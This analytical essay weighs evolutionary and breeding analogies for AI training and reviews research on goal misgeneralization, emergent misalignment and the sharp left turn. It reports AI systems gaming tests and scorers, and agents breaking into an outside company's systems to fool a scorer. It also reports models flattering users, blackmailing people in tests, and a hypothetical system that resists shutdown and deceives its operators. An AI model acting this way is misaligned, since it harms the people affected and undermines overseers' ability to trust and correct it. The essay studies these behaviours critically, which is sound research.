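Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape training, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks that people bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the range of situations that humans face now. If the smartest of these people carefully supervised the breeding programme throughout, he expects that it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

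Dogs are the usual example in the breeding analogy. A January 2026 defence of the analogy points out that dogs have become calmer around people than wolves are, and that many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked. Breeders wanted good companions, so it makes sense to judge dogs by how well they fill that role rather than by whether they maximise their genetic fitness. By that standard, breeding has worked fairly well. The same defence admits that a superintelligent dog might not be safe, because it could decide that ideal owners would be more loving and playful than actual humans, and replace us with them.

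Breeding can also go badly wrong. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* mentions an attempt to breed chickens for high egg production by choosing the hens that laid the most in each coop. This favoured aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of restraining their breeding. The optimist replies that a breeder who had thought about it could have foreseen both results. The chicken breeder had rewarded hens for laying more than their neighbours, and bullying is an easy way to do that. The animals in both cases responded to the selection they were under, but the breeders had misdescribed it.

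A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind the 2025 book, gave a different reply to Christiano, speaking personally. Breeders start from a known animal, and a few hundred generations of breeding leave most of it in place, whereas AI developers start with a network that could turn into almost anything and select only for the behaviour they check. A tiger's coat, for example, hides it from deer, which have trouble telling orange from green, but looks bright orange to an animal with human colour vision. Selection for not being seen by deer left the coat's appearance to other animals free to vary, and a deer would have no way of suspecting the difference. Even with dogs, breeders who wanted the flat faces of pugs and bulldogs also got animals that struggle to breathe.

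The reply explains how good behaviour under test can coexist with unwelcome features elsewhere, but it leaves out how much more control training provides than breeding. A developer can specify the desired output for billions of inputs, whereas a breeder can only choose which dogs have puppies. This is why training can produce a model that speaks English, but no breeding programme could produce a dog that does. Inductive bias determines the features that training leaves open, so these are not random either. But developers do not know which further examples they would need, or which features a network's bias will produce in cases the examples don't cover.

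### Learning within a lifetime

A third comparison is between training a network and learning within one brain. Both brains and networks change their connections in response to prediction errors and rewards, and both can learn from large amounts of language. Pope writes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution's search is more like trying many architectures and settings than like training one model, and that AI developers spend most of their computing power on training. Pope uses this to argue against a prediction of abrupt gains in capability, but it also bears on goals.

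| | What changes | What determines success | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genomes | Survival and reproduction | Existing organisms |
| Selective breeding | Genomes | The breeder's choices | A familiar animal |
| Learning in a lifetime | Connections in one brain | Inherited rewards and errors of prediction | A brain that selection has shaped |
| AI training | Parameters of one network | Errors and rewards that developers define | Random parameters, then a partly trained network |

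If this comparison is the right one, the relevant human evidence is how people's values relate to the rewards in their brains, not to genetic fitness. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the same point about AI that shard theory makes about people: reward strengthens whatever led to it, but usually does not become the goal. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the update after an action is

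new *θ* = *θ* + *α* × reward × (direction that makes the action more likely).

Suppose a system is equally likely to give a polite or a rude reply, and gives the polite one. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the usual S-shaped curve, a reward of 2 raises the probability of politeness to about 62 per cent, and a reward of 4 raises it to about 73 per cent. The reward only sets the size of the update, so the system does not have to detect the reward, think about it or want it to become more polite.

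Turner's point counts against the assumption that a system trained with rewards must want rewards, but it does not prove that no system will. If a system already has a concept of reward and sometimes acts to obtain it, success will strengthen that tendency along with everything else that led to the action. Which tendencies grow most again depends on the data and inductive bias.

The point also changes what the argument from evolution would establish. If Turner is right, many systems will not pursue their literal training objective, just as step 4 states. But developers usually do not want them to. A company that rewards honest answers wants an honest system, not one that values high scores and might seize control of whatever produces them. A gap between the training objective and the system's goal can therefore be a success for the developer, as long as the goal is the one the developer hoped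 the rewards would encourage.

The comparison with a brain has its own weaknesses. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman points out that an AI system is typically trained and then used, whereas a person keeps learning throughout life. He also notes that broad training takes a whole internet's worth of text. He concludes that training resembles evolution more than it resembles human learning.

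Children and trained networks also have different starting points. Children who grow up kind do so with brains that natural selection shaped for social life. *Human Values Are Contingent* guesses at one way this happened. An early human could predict a rival by using her own brain as a model of his, since the two were so alike. Our wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe may be a side effect. A network that predicts people has no human brain to use as a model, so it may learn to predict pain accurately without anything like the wince.

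On the other hand, human rewards are fixed and often bad. Humiliating a rival or getting away with a lie can feel good, so parents and teachers have to work against some of the rewards a child's brain supplies. Developers can choose not to reward such things. As with breeding, this helps only to the extent that they recognise what they are rewarding. A developer who rewards answers that users like may also reward flattery.

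### Would the argument condemn our descendants?

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the book's argument applies equally to our distant descendants. As he reads it, we cannot predict what a mind will want outside the conditions that shaped it, most of the things it could want leave no place for us, and a powerful mind will therefore destroy us. Selection and learning will also make our descendants different from us, they will be far more powerful than we are, and we cannot say exactly what they will want. If the reasoning is sound, we should expect them to lack everything we value and to kill anyone weaker who still lives as we do. Most people do not believe this, so Hanson infers that at least one premise is too strong.

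Supporters of the argument can say that AI will change faster than humans have. Hanson replies that human culture also changes values quickly, and that how much happens may matter more than how many years pass. Supporters can also say that human desires are less flexible than an AI's, but he sees a much smaller difference than they do. He also doubts that past training tells us nothing about what an AI will later want, or that people can influence it only at the start. People might have a long time to observe how AI systems behave and reward them accordingly.

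One response to his post compares values to the design of an engine. Most ways of putting iron together do not make a working engine, but skilled engineers often change an engine's design without ruining it. Random changes to the blueprint would ruin it sooner or later. Similarly, people who value joy can deliberately raise descendants who value it too, and this is how good things would survive.

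The response rebuts the claim that all change is equally dangerous, but it accepts that undirected change in human values would also be dangerous, which is close to what Hanson said the argument implied. AI developers are also deliberately trying to pass on certain values. Whether their changes are more like an engineer's or like random edits to a blueprint depends on how well they understand training. Human parents do not understand brains either, but they can rely on their child having nearly the same kind of brain as they do. This similarity is the best reason to treat descendants and AI systems differently. It supports more concern about AI than about descendants, but not near-certainty that AI's values will be bad.

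### How much the human case establishes

The first conclusion, that training can produce a different goal, is secure. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* itself accepts that a process can select for one criterion and produce creatures with goals other than satisfying it. Humans show that this is possible with natural selection, and the maze shows how it could happen with gradient descent.

How hard the result is to predict depends on what one is trying to predict. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks that aliens who had studied our ancestors carefully could have foreseen that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun more than about gene frequencies. That seems plausible for such broad desires, but few observers would have foreseen frozen desserts or sucralose, which also depended on later inventions. The aliens also study creatures whose drives already exist. Predicting those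 drives from the conditions of selection alone would be much harder. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if evolution started again from something like a jellyfish, it would almost certainly not arrive at the same values. AI developers are in between, since they can examine a system during training but cannot observe it in every situation that matters. The human case therefore supports caution about detailed predictions, but not the book's suggestion that prediction may be impossible in principle.

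The third conclusion is the hardest to support with this evidence, because it is a claim about frequency and humans are a single case. If we began by treating every frequency of mismatched goals from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then after one mismatch in one trial, the probability of a mismatch in the next would be 2/3. That is well short of "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned". The figure also assumes that the next trial is of the same kind. The third premise claims this, but the differences in control and feedback give reason to doubt it.

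More specific evidence would also quickly outweigh such an estimate. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares it to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people. This might be reasonable before the war starts, but reports from the battlefield matter far more once they arrive. Experiments on AI models now provide this more specific kind of evidence, though none yet covers a system as powerful as those the book describes.

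The default could still be bad for reasons that have nothing to do with evolution. The pessimist in the dialogue suggests that a good future might require 100 bits of precision in a system's goals, equivalent to picking out one possibility from about 10³⁰. The optimist thinks that a rough approximation might preserve much of what matters. Training data contain far more than 100 bits, but only those that distinguish the intended goal from its rivals count. In the maze, a million red doors provide no such information, while each success with a blue door provides log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. For a system that may one day have great power, the equivalent of the blue doors would be examples that distinguish wanting to help people from wanting something that requires helping them only while they are in charge.

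## Whether capabilities outrun goals: the sharp left turn

Human evolution also features in a prediction about how an AI system that behaved well throughout training might go wrong later. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which some future system's abilities suddenly extend to new domains but the good behaviour it learned in training does not.

### Soares's prediction

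Soares thinks that an AI will eventually generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need training for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. It would not have to redesign itself either, since humans outdid other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

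He illustrates the danger with an imaginary developer, OpenMind, which trains a system in games and simulations to follow goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system becomes much more capable. Its training against wishful thinking still works, but its training to accept shutdown does not, and it begins to deceive its operators when that is useful.

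Soares expects this difference because accurate reasoning helps with almost every task, so many kinds of training push a system towards it. Nothing similar pushes a system towards the goals its developers prefer, since it can reason equally well in pursuit of many goals. A system that is shut down can rarely achieve its goal, so better reasoning also gives it a motive to resist shutdown.

One commenter accepts that reasoning well and pursuing goals with determination may be related, but asks why an AI should develop both at the same time. Matter and energy are equivalent, yet people learned to harness huge amounts of energy without being able to make human-sized piles of matter from it. Similarly, an AI might become an excellent scientist long before it resists shutdown. Soares's argument suggests a direction of change, but not how soon the trouble would start.

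The prediction is also hard to test in advance. A system that answers moral questions well would not reassure Soares, because he expects such results before the turn. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn, but he does not specify the thresholds.

### Two claims about human history

Soares draws two claims from the human case. First, human abilities rose abruptly. With machines, people fly faster and higher and carry more than any other animal. Second, human goals diverged from fitness as those abilities rose. Even after people could reason about fitness, they kept eating for pleasure, and they invented condoms.

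Either claim could be true without the other, and the claim about goals needs qualification. Soares himself says that our ancestors ate because they were hungry, not because they were pursuing fitness, so people did not lose the goal of fitness when they became more capable. Instead, their existing desires came to serve reproduction less well, and this happened late. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and made humans far more numerous, while the long fall in European birth rates began only in the nineteenth century. For thousands of years, greater ability and reproduction went together. The human case therefore does not support the timing in Soares's prediction that an AI's alignment will fail "in the same stroke" as its abilities leap.

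### Pope's bottleneck

In a 2023 reply, Quintin Pope asks whether human evolution implies a sharp left turn from AIs. He accepts that human abilities jumped but thinks the cause was peculiar to evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they have learned is lost when they die. Their offspring inherit genes, which change only slightly in each generation. Culture let humans pass on some of what they had learned, so later generations could build on it.

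Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates,

while the genome undergoes one round of selection. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The figure is very rough, because it treats a brain update as worth at least as much as a generation of selection on a whole population. But even if it is 1,000 times too high, culture would be 100 times as fast.

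A simple model shows how a gradual improvement in passing on knowledge could have large effects, even if individual brains get no better at discovery. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share *r* of everything it knows. The total settles at 1 / (1 − *r*) units, which is 2 if *r* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If nothing is lost, knowledge grows without limit.

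Pope argues that AI training has no comparable bottleneck, because each update in a large training run builds on the ones before. Developers do train new models from scratch, but the waste is limited because each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest. Reusing their training perfectly would therefore produce a far smaller jump than the human one.

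Pope also rejects the comparison between modern humans and a system that leaves its training environment. Each child learns afresh from the rewards and experiences of its own surroundings, so an ancient forager and a modern city-dweller are more like two separate training runs than one system trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. We should therefore expect them to behave differently.

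According to Pope, an AI developer would reproduce the human jump, for the same reasons, only by doing all of the following:

- deliberately creating a learning process inside the main one, with a training signal that makes no mention of human values
- giving this inner process about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer one
- letting it run without supervision or intervention.

He compares this to a car maker that uses landmines as hubcaps. The cars would explode, but other manufacturers would learn nothing about the safety of their own cars.

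### The record of cumulative culture

Archaeology can partly test Pope's account. Many animals have culture, in that members of a group learn habits from one another. Human culture is also cumulative, meaning each generation adds to what it inherits. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes the result as behaviour that no individual could invent alone. Chimpanzees have traditions and some teaching, but according to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, researchers have found no evidence that they build on earlier techniques beyond tools with three parts.

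*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews how tools and bodies changed in Africa among hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees.

| Years ago (approximate) | Tools and culture | Bodies and brains |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Earliest known stone tools | Toolmakers probably predate our genus, *Homo* |
| 2.9 million | Oldowan tools, mainly sharp flakes struck from stones | Several species may have made them |
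| 1.8 million | Hand-axes appear | *Homo erectus* has a larger brain and smaller teeth |
| 1.7 to 1.5 million | Regular production of bone tools by the end of this period | New features of the frontal lobes begin to appear |
| 800,000 to 600,000 | Definite use of fire, then clear dependence on cumulative culture | Brains more like ours develop over the following period |
| 400,000 | Wooden spears | Brains continue to change in size and structure |

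The dates are approximate because few sites survive and wood rarely lasts as long as stone. Even so, stone tools came more than a million years before *Homo erectus*, and changes in the frontal lobes began about a million years before clear dependence on cumulative culture. This record does not fit a simple sequence in which brains finished evolving and culture then took off. Key argues that brains and culture influenced each other. Better tools could provide richer food, richer food could support larger brains, and larger brains could lead to better tools.

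The early record also suggests that keeping knowledge was not enough for fast progress. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost their skills. They apparently kept those skills for over a million years, yet progress was slow. According to *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, striking an Oldowan flake involves four nested levels of action, such as positioning the stone in order to hit it. A later technique involves six, because the toolmaker first prepares the surface to be struck. It appeared about 500,000 years ago, more than two million years after the first Oldowan tools.

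A growing number of inventions does not show that technology became more complex. *Complexity and technological evolution* criticises the use of two well-known studies as evidence of growing complexity. One counted outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, and the other traced inventions such as the transistor to earlier inventions. Both studies describe accumulation without measuring complexity.

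Human abilities therefore rose abruptly on an evolutionary timescale, though not in a single step. In the last 12,000 years, or about 600 generations, people went from the first farms to spacecraft, while their brains changed far less than their knowledge. This supports Pope's emphasis on culture. But culture may have done more than store what people had learned. One rival explanation is that an invention such as symbolic language made many others possible, like fire and trade, which people could find only by trying out and selecting ideas. In that case, progress had been held back partly by a missing discovery, and the same could still be true of AI.

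### Mowshowitz on evidence from evolution

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's conditions are needlessly strict. He argues that an inner learner could be dangerous even if nobody created it deliberately. It does not need a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process if it is better at the relevant tasks, and supervising it helps only if the supervision works. Pope replies in a comment that his conditions cover only jumps with the same cause as the human one, not every way an AI could become dangerous. That is fair, but it means a system that fails to meet the conditions is not necessarily safe.

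Mowshowitz also argues that the human case must count as evidence. If human abilities had risen slowly over millions of years, and people had consciously maximised their fitness, we would have been reassured. Since this did not happen, he argues, we should be somewhat more worried.

How much more depends on whether the human jump would have happened anyway. Suppose we give a 20 per cent probability to the hypothesis that optimisation processes in general tend to produce sharp left turns, in which case the human one was certain. If such a turn had only a 5 per cent chance of happening in humans without this general tendency, then observing it raises the probability of the hypothesis to

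0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 83 per cent.

If features peculiar to evolution gave the human jump a 95 per cent chance anyway, the probability rises only to 21 per cent. Mowshowitz is right that the human case provides some evidence, though it could be negligible, as Pope says. But Pope's position requires more confidence about why the jump happened than the archaeological record yet justifies.

Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about what a rapid rise in AI capabilities would look like. Pope accepts that it could happen if AI systems helped to design better ones, or sought out data that taught them new skills. Mowshowitz thinks both closely resemble human culture, since people work out how to teach one another and prepare material for their children to learn from. Many copies of a system that could do human-level research much faster than people might speed up progress by orders of magnitude.

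The time experiments take would limit the gain. Suppose a person takes a week to plan an experiment that has a 50 per cent chance of success, while an AI takes an hour and has a 75 per cent chance. If the experiment then takes three weeks to run, the AI succeeds only about twice as often. More copies of the AI could run more experiments at once, but only with enough equipment.

Pope adds that even very rapid progress would not be a sharp left turn unless earlier good behaviour also broke down. He compared eight alignment techniques with eleven advances in AI capabilities and expected no catastrophic conflict between any pair, even though the advances' developers had made little effort to avoid such conflicts. Mowshowitz replies that the existing techniques had worked on systems of roughly similar ability, while the worry is that they will fail on much more capable ones.

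### Byrnes on learning without a teacher

Steven Byrnes thinks Pope's account omits an important difference between people and language models. In a comment on Pope's essay, he imagines locking mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new training data. AlphaZero also kept improving in this way. Byrnes said in 2023 that language models could not yet do this across many subjects, but he expected later systems to.

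Pope replied that this kind of learning requires a system to judge its answers better than it can produce them. The system can then generate many answers, train on the best and repeat until its judgement is no longer good enough. Judging is easy in chess, because the rules determine who has won, but harder for scientific theories and military strategies.

Byrnes's side can answer that human judgement also improves with practice, even when no one supplies the right answers. Progress like ours needs people or systems that produce new ideas, select the good ones and build on them. The Oldowan record illustrates why passing on ideas is not enough. Language models learn from humanity's accumulated knowledge, but people did most of the selecting. A system that could do the producing, selecting and building by itself might move far beyond what people knew, and it would keep encountering options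 its developers had never considered. Byrnes expects such systems because people already learn this way, which shows that it is possible, and because the ability would be useful in every field.

Some people draw the opposite lesson about goals, because it is often easier to know what we want than how to get it. Most of us don't know how to make a deadly new virus, but we know we don't want anyone to make one. An AI that understood and shared this preference could apply it to discoveries well beyond its present abilities. Pessimists reply that a preference learned in familiar situations may not survive many rounds of new ideas, even if the system still understands it. Supervision matters to both arguments. If people review each important discovery, they can say what they want done with it, but if a system makes thousands of discoveries before anyone looks, what happens to them depends more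 on its own goals.

### Whether AI systems meet Pope's conditions

Some methods for training AI already resemble the way people pass on culture. By 2023, developers were using language models to rewrite texts and then training the same models on the results. Pope considers such methods riskier than improvements in a network's design, because a model's values depend heavily on its data and repeated rounds might gradually change those values. But he does not think these methods would give models access to a huge amount of previously unused learning.

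AI systems may have such a reserve in what they learn while people use them. When a system works out how to do a long task, its parameters usually stay the same, so the lesson is lost at the end of the session unless someone saves it in notes or uses it for training. Pope describes a similar loss when animals die. His argument that training wastes little computing power does not show how much of what systems learn during use is lost.

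| Pope's condition | Human evolution | An ordinary training run | Systems that teach one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inner training signal ignores the intended goal | Yes, because the brain's rewards do not refer to fitness | No separate inner process, and developers choose the signal | Depends on which lessons the systems keep |
| The inner process does vastly more learning | Yes, about a billion updates per generation | No | Depends on how much they learn between outside corrections |
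| Nobody supervises the inner process | Yes | Developers can inspect or stop the run | Depends on how closely people check what passes between systems |

An AI that writes instructions for another, or trains it on selected examples, does not necessarily meet these conditions. The systems come closer when they choose what they learn and run for a long time between checks. Long tasks alone are not enough, because a system that forgets everything afterwards cannot build on what it learned.

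Byrnes suggests that the AI industry as a whole could meet the conditions. Companies start many training runs, some with objectives that ignore human values, and competitors copy the methods that score best. This competition optimises far less strongly than the runs themselves, and some developers may not supervise their runs carefully. The comparison is looser than the one with individual brains, because companies already pass on their methods and data, so less learning is lost that could later be preserved. The comparison still shows that one careful developer cannot guarantee that nobody will meet the conditions.

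Soares's sharp left turn, Mowshowitz's rapid acceleration and Pope's expectation that alignment will carry over are all forecasts. Pope suggests testing part of the argument by applying an alignment technique and a method for increasing capabilities to the same system, then measuring whether the alignment technique becomes less effective. Researchers could run the same test on systems that learn from one another by checking after each round whether they still accept correction. Good results would not rule out failure at much higher levels of ability, but a steady decline would be the kind of early warning that Soares doubts we will get.

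## What trained AI systems show about the argument

Three predictions about trained AI systems follow from the evolutionary argument. The systems will pursue proxies that correlated with the objective during training. Under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those of training, these proxies will lead the systems away from what their developers intended. It will also be hard to predict the systems' goals from the training objective.

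Experiments now provide evidence on all three. Both sides expect some failures, so a result favours one side only if the other had less reason to expect it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce unintended goals by default, in ways that developers cannot foresee. Their critics expect training to teach systems roughly what developers reward, with failures that developers can understand and correct.

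### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran an early test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, final version 2022). They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin gives a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

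To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxies in one system, with the agent's actions following "go right" and its reward estimates following "reach the wall".

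Measuring how often the agent gets the coin can hide this kind of failure. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a program that chose at random among rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path.

CoinRun supports the first two predictions, at least for small networks in simple games. It gives less support to the third, because the researchers deliberately made the coin and the right-hand end coincide. In another experiment, which is more informative about the third prediction, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the agent's preference for colour came from its inductive bias.

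Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make an agent seek them anywhere. Critics of the evolutionary argument can point out that the fix required little variety, and its supporters can reply that the researchers already knew what to vary. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, since an agent can run to the right without comparing plans for getting there.

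### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, giving it further training on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

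In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. The effect is not always rare. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers to 26.8 per cent of unrelated prompts after narrow training in medicine, 34.5 per cent after finance and 27.3 per cent after sport.

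Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity, which they called a "toxic persona", in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from human writing, and that training on bad advice brings out a bad one.

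This supports the third prediction, because hardly anyone would have inferred praise for Nazis from an objective of writing flawed code. Unlike in the evolutionary case, though, the model did learn the behaviour that the training rewarded. Its additional behaviour also resembled a familiar human type, whereas natural selection had no ready-made characters to draw on.

Some of the results of training are also becoming predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing a fifth of the harmful examples can lower the rate of misalignment by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones are removed. The training objective alone is a poor guide to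 the result, but developers can also look at the model's internal activity and the choice of examples.

### Repairs that pass the usual tests

In Wang and colleagues' tests, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress emergent misalignment in a model that had learned to write insecure code. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such repairs can leave the problem in place under particular conditions. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers during training, then asked general questions both in the usual way and with an instruction to format the answer like code.

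| Model and share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, usual format | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Cues from the training data also brought out misbehaviour in models that were trained on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

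These results are a reason not to treat good scores on standard tests as proof of good values. Developers may still be able to find the remaining problems, because the triggers resembled the training data and a developer who knows that data has some idea where to look. The repairs often lowered the rate of misbehaviour when the triggers were present.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing the intended task. For instance, a programming model might alter the tests that check its code. The other behaviors a model learns from such cheating seem to vary. Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. A 2025 Anthropic study found wider misalignment after reward hacking in environments the company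 used to train its own models.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models on conversations with simulated users and rewarded answers that would please the users. Half of the users wanted approval for bad decisions or agreement with their opinions. One trained model said "Go for it!" to a 23-year-old who was thinking of smoking to stay thin for a modelling career, but it suggested healthy ways of coping with stress to a cautious new parent.

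Larger models exploited such users less when playing a life coach (a correlation of −0.84 between size and harmful behaviour) but more when acting as general assistants (+0.81). Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would behave harmfully. These results support the third prediction, since the reward in both settings was the user's satisfaction.

The same study contains some evidence for the critics. The models learned only from their own answers, so if a model rarely gave harmful answers, training had few to reinforce. Natural selection can likewise act only on existing variants. Good behaviour from earlier training can therefore give some protection against a bad reward later.

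### Agents that wanted to understand the scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of an outside company. The early explanation, in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. But the research organisation METR investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They had found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would notice, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

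This fits the first two predictions. Solving a task goes together with getting a passing score when the task is possible, but an agent can pass an impossible task only without solving it. Yet the agents' apparent aim was not as far from their training as ice cream is from genetic fitness. If their training had rewarded passing scores, they were pursuing something close to what it literally rewarded, which would be a failure of outer rather than inner alignment.

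In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that before she joined the investigation, she too assumed the agents wanted the answers. She was also surprised that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for other agents. Her mistake shows how hard it can be to infer motives from an outline of what happened. It is weaker evidence that someone with full knowledge of the agents' training could not have predicted those motives.

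Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, notes that some agents had other reasons for joining the attack and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage that a reader quotes in a LessWrong discussion of the report. The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning. There was so much of it that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse it.

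### Good behaviour that carries over

There is also evidence that intended behaviour can extend beyond the training data. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and power seeking. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and received the model's scores on several benchmarks.

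The agents reduced all ten failures. The top methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

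Methods the agents developed using only one benchmark did not generalise. Similarly, the agent in CoinRun learned to seek the coin only after the coin's position varied. In both cases, variety helped separate the intended behaviour from easier substitutes.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the released version's 72 per cent.

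These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training has no predictable effect on how a model behaves in new situations. They are weaker evidence about goals, because a model could score better for several reasons. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they studied only failures that researchers already know how to measure. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, though never by enough to fail the study's check for lost abilities. The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), though none of the reported methods came from those attempts.

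Harder problems could leave more room for undetected mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when nobody can reliably check the work, optimisation will tend to leave the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice. A safety assessment based on research containing these errors could be far too confident.

### Whether direct evidence should replace the analogy

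Some critics think that evidence from AI systems should now replace the comparison with evolution. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and offer almost no experimental support for their central claim. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations absent from the training data, and rarely catch them plotting against anyone. Barnett and colleagues argue that if the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, it is in effect unfalsifiable.

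Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence in their online supplement, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users excessively. They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all distinctly human. The toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found supports this reply. But one reader of the essay points out that a system with human preferences could also be dangerous if it were far more powerful than everyone else.

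The two sides also disagree about what friendly behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it weak evidence, because developers trained the models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to work plans to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out that we have long experience of human motives, and that nobody produced the colleague's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting her brain.

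Additional friendly conversations with an AI system may not show which goals it has learned, just as more mazes with red doors could not show which goal an agent had learned. Misbehaviour can be more informative, because it occurs despite training against it. But supporters of the analogy cannot count every failure of present systems in their favour while dismissing every success as irrelevant to future ones, because both come from systems that lack the abilities the argument is about.

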